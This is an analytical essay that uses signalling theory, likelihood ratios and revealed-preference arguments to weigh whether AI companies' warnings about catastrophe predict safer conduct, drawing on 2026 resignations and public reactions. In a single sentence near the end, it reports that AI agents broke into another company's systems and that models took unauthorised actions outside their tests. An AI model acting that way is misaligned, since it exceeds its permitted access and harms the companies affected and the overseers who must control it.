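# Is an AI Developer's Stated Concern About Catastrophe Evidence That It Will Act More Safely?

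## What the dispute is about and what would count as evidence

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, and others include Google, Meta and xAI. Leaders of several of these companies have said publicly that AI poses catastrophic risk, meaning that it could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because AI systems act on their own. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and both called for slower development in September 2026, as ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) recounts. Meanwhile, their companies are competing to build stronger models.

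Some people expect a company whose leaders fear a catastrophe to take more care than one whose leaders do not. Others reason from revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they choose rather than what they say, and conclude that nobody would build something they truly expected to be so dangerous. On that view, the warnings need another explanation. One, given by Serazio (2026) in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, is that talk of extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a worried person can have good reason to build it carefully. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI was impossible.

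### Sincerity, prediction and adequacy

The dispute mixes three questions. The first is sincerity, or whether the speakers believe what they say. The second is prediction, or whether companies that voice concern act more safely than companies that do not. The third is adequacy, or whether the companies' conduct is safe enough given what is at stake.

Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. A chief executive may be sincerely concerned about catastrophe and still run a company that behaves like its rivals, because investors insist on it or because someone worse might otherwise build the same model a few months later. Companies can also adopt precautions without believing in the danger. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had decided their choice, and reports that those companies then took more interest in the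 practice, though they may simply have wanted the recruits. And a company can be safer than all its competitors without being safe. If, hypothetically, it had an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe and every other developer had a 10% chance, few people would call it safe.

A prediction that a developer will act more safely also needs a comparison, most naturally with what another developer would do in the same position. Amodei makes a bolder claim, that a company run on Anthropic's principles could lower the total risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist. The first claim could be true and the second false, because a careful company at the front of the field may push its rivals to hurry. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

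Much of the public argument is only about sincerity. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and before Amodei worked in technology. Alexander adds that researchers with no company to promote are just as worried, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or higher. This is good evidence that Amodei did not invent the warnings to sell a product, but much weaker evidence about conduct. By Alexander's own account, for example, the safety-minded faction that Amodei led at OpenAI in the late 2010s usually lost to a business-minded one.

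### How far a piece of evidence should move belief

The likelihood ratio is a way to state the disagreement exactly. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change belief in the hypothesis. The further the ratio is from 1, the more belief should change.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company would give up large profits for safety. Suppose also that 90% of the companies that would make this sacrifice voice concern about catastrophe, as do 60% of those that would not. These figures are illustrative; nobody has measured them. A company that would make the sacrifice is then 1.5 times as likely to voice concern as one that would not. Out of 100 companies, 30 would make the sacrifice, and 27 of them voice concern. Of the other 70,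 42 voice concern. So 27 of the 69 companies that voice concern would make the sacrifice, and hearing a company voice concern raises the outsider's estimate from 30% to about 39%.

Now suppose that 50% of the companies willing to make the sacrifice take some expensive precaution, and only 5% of the others do. That ratio is 10, and it raises 30% to about 81%. The same arithmetic covers a company that stays silent or skips the precaution:

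| What the outsider sees | If the company would give up large profits | If it would not | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It voices concern | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| It stays silent | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 10% |
| It takes the expensive precaution | 50% | 5% | 10 | 81% |
| It does not take the precaution | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 18% |

With these figures, a company's silence about catastrophe is stronger evidence than a statement of concern, because most companies voice concern. The ratios in the table also can't simply be multiplied, because a company that takes an expensive precaution has nearly always talked about the danger too. An outsider who has already seen the precaution therefore learns almost nothing more from the talk.

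The strength of a warning as evidence depends on the second column of percentages, which covers the companies that would not make the sacrifice. A warning is good evidence that a company would make the sacrifice if these companies rarely issue warnings, but it is no evidence if they issue them as often as the others do, even if some of the warnings are sincere.

### Cheap talk

Economists have studied when a statement can be informative even though the speaker would lie if lying were to their advantage. They call a statement "cheap talk" if making it does not itself leave the speaker worse off, whether or not it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who has information that a receiver lacks, and a receiver who then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth, and the message is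 more informative the closer the two parties' preferences are.

A simple example shows how quickly developers' statements become less informative as their incentive to exaggerate grows. Suppose a developer's true caution is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A regulator wants to treat each developer according to its true caution, and each developer wants the regulator to think it is 0.1 more cautious than it is. Their statements can then credibly separate developers into at most two groups, those below 0.3 and those above. A developer at exactly 0.3 wants the regulator to believe 0.4. The regulator assumes 0.15 after hearing the lower group's message and 0.65 after hearing the upper group's. Both are equally far from 0.4, so this developer has no reason to prefer either message. Once developers want to overstate their caution by 0.25 or more, their statements carry no information.

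Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the same logic with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her ability, while the employer does not. If Sally would be bored in an easy job when her ability is high and miserable in a hard job when it is low, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the hard job regardless of her ability because it pays better, she will always claim high ability, and the employer will learn nothing from her claim.

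A frontier developer addressing lawmakers or worried recruits looks more like the Sally who wants the better-paid job, because it gains from a reputation for care whether or not it is careful. The match is imperfect, though. Farrell and Rabin note that real listeners start from the literal meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. For AI companies that question has more than one answer, since a warning may please recruits, frighten customers or invite regulation. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei complained that speaking about risks and supporting regulation had brought accusations of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Serazio's argument implies instead that a warning can do a company more good than harm. Neither account settles how much a warning proves, which depends on whether a careless company would find the same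 warning less worthwhile.

### Costly signals

That last condition comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). A costly signal is an act or statement that is more expensive for an insincere party than for a sincere one, and Spence showed why expense alone is not enough. In the paper's example, an employer cannot tell workers who are worth 1 to it from workers who are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers one half. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers won't get the education if 2 − *y* is less than 1, which means *y* is above 1. More productive workers will get it if 2 − *y*/2 is more than 1, which means *y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, even if the education teaches nobody anything useful. If education cost both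 groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

Postponing a product loses an AI company roughly the same revenue whether or not its leaders worry about catastrophe. Postponement distinguishes worried companies from unworried ones only because a worried company values the lower risk it gets in return, while an unworried one gets publicity at best. It is weaker evidence when the company loses little by waiting, either because it has a long lead or because it was short of computing power anyway. Spence also noted that a signal may be informative about one quality and not about another. Money spent on preventing theft of a model protects the company's profits as well as the public, so it is poor evidence that the company is willing to give up profits.

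Unlike Spence's job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, frontier developers speak to the same audiences year after year, so their words alone can become costly signals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts a statement as a costly signal if the speaker will suffer politically, reputationally or financially for going back on it. It calls this mechanism "tying hands" and gives public commitments to test AI models as an example. Its other mechanisms require money or effort: costs sunk at the start, such as testing facilities; instalments that fall due later, such as continuing verification; and costs that the signaller can recover over time, such as investment in more interpretable models. A public promise ties a developer's hands only if it is specific enough for outsiders to notice a breach and somebody then penalises the developer,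 and "We take safety seriously" meets neither condition.

### What a developer's words can signal

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies this theory to AI companies. Rosenstock treats anything a company visibly does, says or leaves unsaid as a possible signal, whose meaning depends on how reliably it accompanies the conduct in question, not on the sender's intention. That reliability depends on how hard it is to send the signal without engaging in the conduct. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it is agile, because a feeble gazelle cannot make the leap. Bright colours on a frog warn of poison, but harmless frogs can have them too. Making an easily faked signal more burdensome to send can make it reliable, provided the burden does not also deter honest senders.

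By this standard, explicit commitments to behave ethically "do not and cannot on their own" signal ethical intent. Rosenstock does not accuse anyone of lying. The people who write a company's principles may report their intentions honestly, but the document may still be useless for predicting what the company will do, because pressures inside and outside the company determine its behavior.

The paper is a conceptual framework with no data on companies, and one of its claims is too strong. Rosenstock holds that outsiders cannot tell an honest promiser from a dishonest one because they cannot detect intentions. Outsiders cannot observe intentions, but timing can be evidence of them. Amodei made his 2013 remarks when there was no AI company to promote, so a commercial motive is improbable. The likelihood ratio of the same statement can therefore vary with when it is made.

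Rosenstock expects ratios to fall over time because once audiences reward a signal, companies that lack the underlying quality start to send it. Shared pledges are the extreme case, since companies with and without that quality send the same signal. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that the White House obtained the same eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the White House meeting. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the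 terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

If every company signs, careful and careless alike, the probability of a signature is 100% on either hypothesis. The ratio is 1, and the outsider who began at 30% stays at 30%. Such a pledge may still do some good, since it gives critics a standard to hold the signers to. But an outsider has to look at what each company did afterwards to tell the careful signers from the careless ones.

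### Safety-washing and the price of acting alone

A company has reason to look safer than it is when it benefits from a reputation for safety and outsiders can't easily check its practice. Safety-washing means presenting a company or product as safer than its practice warrants. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", as when a hotel asks guests to reuse towels for the sake of the planet and keeps the money it saves on laundry, the classic example. An AI company might publicise a safety team that has no power to delay a product, or talk about "safety" when it means politeness, without anyone lying. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes a similar process within research, where work by safety teams or famous safety researchers often gets the label "safety" by default, whatever its content.

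People looking for something firmer than stated concern usually turn to a company's safety framework, its published policy on how it tests models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. A framework can contain unilateral commitments, which bind the company whatever its competitors do, or conditional ones, which bind it only if others act too.

AI companies are racing, so if careful development takes extra time or money, a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that do not. All of them may then keep going although each would prefer that everyone slowed, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies said in a July 2026 petition that no single company could slow down by itself under "intense competitive pressure".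 Because of this pressure, a sacrifice a company makes alone is better evidence of concern than the same sacrifice made together with its rivals. The pressure also makes a company's failure to slow down weaker evidence that it is insincere, because a sincere company might judge that stopping alone would only give its place to a less careful rival, though an insincere company can offer the same excuse.

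## The September 2026 warnings and the ways they were read

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years working on training large models, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible.

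Coxon also wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is out. To head off suspicion about their motives, he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private.

Two colleagues who were staying at Anthropic backed him within a day, in posts quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic "is trying its best", but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far smarter than any human) and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that "the more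 senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 on which more senior people had made much the same argument. But Coxon's post passed 150 million views, and it came weeks before Anthropic hoped to go public. The company had filed confidentially in June and was reportedly aiming to list in mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing.

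### Five readings

Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes the most careful version of the marketing argument, without accusing anyone of lying. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real but argues that the warnings are part of the sales pitch anyway, "intentional or not". AI companies have spent so much that their investments will pay off only if people adopt AI in nearly every part of life, and people will do that only if they think the technology is extraordinarily good. A warning that AI could end civilisation suggests that it is also capable enough for everyday office work. Serazio notes that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development sounded much like Coxon, and that hundreds of billions of dollars have been invested since. This comparison does little to support the marketing reading, because investment made after the letter is a poor explanation for it.

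Hubinger holds that the fear is sincere and the company is doing its best. This is compatible with Serazio's view, which concerns what the warnings do for the companies rather than what the speakers believe. Hubinger can mean every word of a warning that raises Anthropic's valuation. So whether a warning was profitable is weak evidence of whether the speaker believed it. Profitability matters more for predicting conduct, because if warnings are profitable, careless companies also have a reason to issue them.

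Hubinger's sincerity is well supported. Joe Benton worked under him at Anthropic and left in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that Hubinger means what he says and has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since before language models became lucrative. It would also be strange for Hubinger to invent an admission that his employer has no plan in order to help it. The survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites shows that the figure is not peculiar to Anthropic. All such figures are personal guesses about an unprecedented event, and some researchers reject them entirely. Gary Marcus, for example, said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans.

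Hubinger's claim that Anthropic is "trying its best" is harder to accept on his word than his account of his own views, because he is judging his employer against a standard nobody has defined. The most useful corroboration comes from Coxon, who said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Coxon's statement carries weight because he is a critic, but he had been there for only four months. Even if Anthropic is doing its best, Hubinger's post implies that this is not yet enough.

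In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, responds to Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. He thinks that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but does not think the same of Altman or Elon Musk. Still, he argues that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions" and writes, "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf adds that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, for instance by making its rivals adopt the testing and auditing that it already does.

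The listing is weaker evidence than Karpf suggests. A worried chief executive who thinks Anthropic must stay at the frontier to do any good needs investors' money just as much as an ambitious one. The point about the proposals is stronger, but a company that adopted a practice out of worry would also want everyone else to adopt it. A proposal that would burden Anthropic more than its rivals would be better evidence of its priorities. Karpf also predicts that Anthropic will revise its proposals if they get in its way, and outsiders can check that prediction against the company's record.

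David Krueger, an AI researcher, was more sympathetic in his testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (available at openparliament.ca). He called the idea that the concerns are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", since they are decades old. He said executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but mostly they are desperate because they see that they are a few years from building something that scares them, and they want someone to step in and defuse the race. Krueger thinks they are wrong to believe that nobody can. He argued that the race could not continue at anything like its current pace if nobody could get huge quantities of computer chips. Benton also writes that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race.

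This reading fits almost any conduct, because a company can blame any shortcut on the race. Krueger himself mentioned other motives, including making "tons of money" and, for some people, a wish to see AI replace humanity. Coxon told Axios that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China, which can help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, the companies are partly responsible for the pressure to race.

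Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, consider the quarrel irrelevant. In a companion piece, *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they write that whether people benefit from discussing the danger has no bearing on whether it is real. They do not defend the executives, however, and contrast Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence with his 2023 testimony to Congress, which by their account covered privacy, disinformation and other concerns but not that threat.

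Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no fact about chief executives can settle how a superintelligent machine would behave, and they concede that we can learn "a little about how much to trust the CEOs" from an executive's incentives. But most people can't assess the technical arguments and have to rely on testimony, so it matters to them whether a witness gains by giving it. They can give more weight to the many witnesses who don't. A legislator deciding how closely to supervise Anthropic also needs to predict what Anthropic will do, which requires more than a correct theory of superintelligence.

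### Does talk of extinction sell?

If the warnings work as advertising, investors should like them, or at least not mind. Axios asked several people in finance about this that week for *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, said that whether a company might end civilisation does not necessarily come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that investors were concentrating on revenue, and that attention is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the tour in which a company pitches to investors before listing. The article also describes how fear could raise revenue: if AI is that dangerous, spending on it is no longer optional, because companies and governments need it to defend themselves.

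Others were less sure. The investor Paul Kedrosky said that opinion was "all over the map", and that some investors thought the talk could backfire if it led the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute theirs. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried far less about extinction than about an operational or security failure with real financial consequences. These are a few people's remarks, not a measurement of share prices, but they show that talk of extinction need not frighten investors away, so it hurts a company less than one might think. They don't show that a company would gain by starting such talk.

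The reaction in Washington was more threatening. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* recounts that David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic's listing must wait until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Neither would be welcome to a company about to sell shares. Anthropic's spokesperson responded by stressing enormous benefits as well as unprecedented risks, and said the company was building models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. If that was marketing, it promoted Anthropic's carefulness. It therefore deserves more suspicion here than marketing that promotes a product's power, because outsiders are trying to judge how careful the company is.

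If executives were exaggerating the danger as marketing, they should sound more alarmed in public than in private. Coxon reported that they sound more alarmed in private. Axios offered less direct support, as its reporters had been talking for months with dozens of people inside the companies and found them "increasingly spooked". An employee of a leading AI company, who had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant", told the journalist Garrison Lovely that they thought the concern was usually genuine. All of these accounts come from insiders or from reporters who depend on them, though Coxon at least had given up his financial interest in Anthropic.

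Lovely also made a broader comparison. In December 2024, for Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, he went through what the leaders of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and all nine had grown richer during the AI boom. If talk of extinction served their interests, Lovely reasoned, their leaders should have been promoting it. He found that Musk was the only current leader of such a firm to state explicitly that AI threatens human existence. Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it:

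- Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast.
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical".
- Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped".
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven.

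There were partial exceptions. In 2023, Sundar Pichai of Google said the downside of the technology was that humanity might at some point lose control of it, and Microsoft's chief technology officer signed that year's statement on extinction.

Lovely found the same tendency over time among the executives who did warn. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". By November 2023 he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on AI did not mention extinction. Amodei published a long essay in October 2024 about how well things could go, partly in response to his reputation as a doomsayer. Lovely argues that investors, lawyers and the threat of regulation push a growing company to sound optimistic, though he allows that some executives may have changed their minds.

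This is good evidence against the idea that the technology industry as a whole invented the danger, but weaker evidence about Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon have large established businesses that a scare could hurt, while a young company raising money on the promise of a transformative technology might gain from one. The trend has also reversed since Lovely wrote. By September 2026 both Altman and Amodei were warning of the danger again as their companies prepared to go public. The timing fits the marketing reading, but it also fits sincere concern, because in the same months AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions outside their tests.

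### What a resignation is evidence of

People who give up money to speak are more believable than people who earn money while speaking. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested, and an employee who thought the danger was exaggerated would have had an obvious reason to wait. In Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said that leaving without the shares meant he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still has a financial interest in the industry because he holds shares in OpenAI, though his post also attacked OpenAI.

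Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger risk in 2024. He left OpenAI that April because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals humans at most tasks. Departing employees had to promise not to criticise OpenAI or risk losing their shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI withdrew the threat after the terms became public, but he had already made his choice. His willingness to accept that loss is strong evidence that he believed what he said and wanted to be free to say more.

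A departure that involves personal sacrifice is weaker evidence about the company. Coxon objected mainly to the race itself, and he expected companies to cut corners in future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Someone with that objection would leave the most careful company in the race as readily as the least careful one, so his resignation hardly helps an outsider judge whether Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI. His comments about the two workforces help more, because he had worked in both. Some public resignations are also about issues other than catastrophe. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

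David Robinson's account of OpenAI is more about conduct. Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI issues with its major products, and he left in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his essay in *The Atlantic* explaining why he left. Robinson wrote that OpenAI works by trial and error, finding problems and then improving its safeguards. In his view, this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

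Robinson did not accuse anyone of bad faith. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". He said they were too busy rushing from one launch to the next to consider big changes. If that is accurate, OpenAI's staff could be sincere and its conduct could still fall short, which is why Robinson thinks stronger incentives have to come from outside the company. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is strengthening security and monitoring. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, but said the decision to speak was his alone. An outsider can check some of what he described without trusting him, such as how many people OpenAI has hired from aviation or nuclear power.

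His complaint resembles one from two years earlier. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. When people in different jobs make similar complaints years apart, a personal grudge is a less likely explanation, though they may have read and influenced one another.

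### Who leaves and who gets hired

Neither the people who leave a company nor the people who join it are a random sample of its staff, which distorts what an outsider can learn from employees.

Marks remarked that senior staff are the most worried. Perhaps they have seen stronger models and understand better how little control anyone has over them. But former OpenAI employees who cared about safety founded Anthropic, and people who joined early are likely to share that concern and to be senior by now, so senior staff could be the most worried even if nobody had learned anything alarming on the job. Surveys of the same employees over several years could help distinguish these explanations by showing whether people become more worried as they rise or were already worried when they arrived.

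Anthropic's recruitment may strengthen the effect. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reported that the company asked job applicants how they would feel if its stock went to zero. One applicant admitted that they would not be happy, and later wrote that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". A company that wants staff who care about more than money has good reason to ask. But once applicants know the question is coming, those who mainly want the shares can learn to give the right answer, so the company probably hires some of them along with people who care about the mission.

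Departures have the opposite effect, because if the most worried people resign, those who remain will on average be less worried. A company can then look calmer from outside without having become safer. Several AGI safety researchers had left OpenAI by August 2024. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI's risks, and that the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. He could only guess at his colleagues' reasons for leaving. Former employees' silence is also hard to interpret when some have signed promises not to criticise the company, as OpenAI's exit terms required before it reversed that policy.

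Counting resignations can therefore mislead. Suppose one company employs 200 people who take catastrophic risk seriously, and 2% of them resign in protest in a year. Another employs ten such people, and 20% of them resign. The first company has four resignations and the second only two, although the worried staff at the second were ten times as likely to leave. A company that employs nobody who worries about catastrophe will have none. Nolan observes that most of the public criticism from departing researchers had been about OpenAI, while Anthropic had largely avoided it until Coxon. Anthropic has presented itself as the company most concerned with safety and presumably attracts many worried people, so the earlier quiet was modest evidence in its favour. The evidence would be better if anyone had published how many such people each company employs.

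Those who stay also have reasons to judge their employer favourably. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, described his own case in an open letter on 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He writes that for years he played down warnings from colleagues because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He calls this "motivated reasoning, believing what I needed to believe", and urges safety-minded staff to ask whether they want to be part of the race. In his view, their work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because safety efforts sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

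Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in people leaving, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and the letter says that it lacks "time, and people like you". Neither point shows that he is wrong about what safety staff can achieve. But if he is wrong, following his advice would do harm. The developers would lose the employees most likely to object from inside, and the public would lose witnesses like Hubinger, who can still see what the company is doing. Resignations would also fall in later years because few people who might resign over safety would remain, and an outsider could easily mistake that for good news.

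## What building a technology one fears does and does not reveal

Karpf complains that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public." This is a mild form of the common argument that AI developers would stop if they believed what they say about the danger.

A blunter form of this argument dates from 2023, when OpenAI set up a team to assess catastrophic risks from its models. An employee advertised the team's jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good. In the comments on the advertisement, leopold's *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, one person asked whether senior management would actually stop if the team concluded that this was the best way to reduce the risk. Nobody answered, and the commenter then argued that no financial incentive could rationally outweigh a risk of extinction, because a few extra tens of millions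 of dollars are no use to anyone if civilisation is gone. The commenter concluded that people who carried on must be lying or deceiving themselves, and that their revealed preferences showed they valued "a little extra money, power, and status" above making everyone, including themselves, much safer.

Another commenter, Sharmake, replied that this left out people who think AI progress could reduce the danger. The first commenter answered that this was like believing a precipice gets easier to avoid as one approaches it. Someone else pointed out that if one company stops, the others don't have to. These replies are about what developers think would happen if they stopped, which cannot be determined just from the fact that they are building.

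### Inferring wants from choices

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of consumer choice without reference to consumers' minds, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). Economists had assumed that people seek satisfaction, which they called utility, but had no way to measure it. Samuelson wanted to work from choices alone, provided they were consistent. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* gives the basic requirement, the weak axiom of revealed preference: a person who has chosen *x* when *y* was available must not choose *y* on another occasion when *x* is available. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) recounts that later economists worked out how to construct a utility function from a limited set of consistent choices, and that economists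 now use such functions to predict choices they have not observed.

An outsider trying to predict an AI company's choices can sensibly give more weight to what the company does than to what it says. But this method works best with many choices made under different incentives, such as the thousands a shopper makes at different prices. Frontier developers have mostly faced one choice repeatedly, whether to train the next model, and each time both money and competition have favoured training it.

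A more basic objection is that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believed. In Beck's example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's later food choices badly. *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman, 2000) argues that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. In Hausman's view, economists were right to want testable theories but wrong to think that this meant avoiding beliefs and other states they could not observe.

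*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) argues that economists need to admit mental states only to a limited extent, when they describe the options a person is choosing between. Beck rejects the recent defences of the theory. This disagreement hardly matters for judging an AI developer, because even on Thoma's account, whether the company's choice is best described as "add to the danger" or "build it before someone worse does" depends on what its leaders believe.

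Amartya Sen raised a different problem, that people sometimes choose against their own wants. A guest may want the last apple but be too polite to take it. *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (Sen, 1973) applies this to the prisoner's dilemma. Players who follow a moral code may cooperate as if they cared about each other, and both do better for it, but their behaviour no longer shows what they want. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) distinguishes sympathy, in which other people's suffering makes the chooser feel worse, from commitment, in which someone acts on principle at the expense of their own welfare. Sen also argued that a single ranking of outcomes cannot adequately describe a person, because people also rank their own rankings. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette but wish not to want it.

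An executive could keep building out of a sense of obligation to colleagues and investors while wishing to be someone who would walk away. A sense of obligation can also benefit the public. A developer that takes a precaution only out of fear may drop it when its leaders feel less afraid, but one that takes it because it promised to will continue.

### Three builders who make the same choice

A small model shows how much depends on beliefs. Let *B* be the benefit a developer expects from building and *L* the weight it gives to a catastrophe, in the same units. Let *q1* be its estimate of the chance of catastrophe if it builds, and *q0* its estimate if it abstains. Building is then worth *B* − *q1L* to the developer, and abstaining is worth −*q0L*. It builds if

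*B* > (*q1* − *q0*)*L*

The risk of catastrophe gives a developer a reason not to build only to the extent that it thinks building would add to that risk. A developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% has as much reason to build as one that puts it at 0.1%, if each thinks its own decision doesn't change the risk.

Suppose *L* is 100, so that a benefit of 1 exactly offsets one extra percentage point of risk. The invented figures below describe three developers with different beliefs.

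| Builder | Chance of catastrophe if it abstains | Chance if it builds | Added risk times 100 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sceptic sees almost no danger | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | Builds for any benefit above 0 |
| The guardian thinks its rivals are worse | 20% | 18% | −2 | Builds even if the benefit is 0 |
| The gambler thinks it adds to the danger | 20% | 22% | 2 | Builds, because it expects a benefit of 5 |

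All three build, so an outsider who knows only that a company is building can't tell which of them it is. The likelihood ratio between any two is 1. The accusation on the forum fits only the gambler, and even the gambler need not be greedy, because *B* can include benefits to other people. Amodei gives the "great benefits" of AI as one reason for continuing. The gambler is still worrying, because it weighs benefits it has chosen against a risk that everyone bears. Someone who gave catastrophe a weight of 1,000 would accept the same two percentage points of risk only for a benefit of more than 20.

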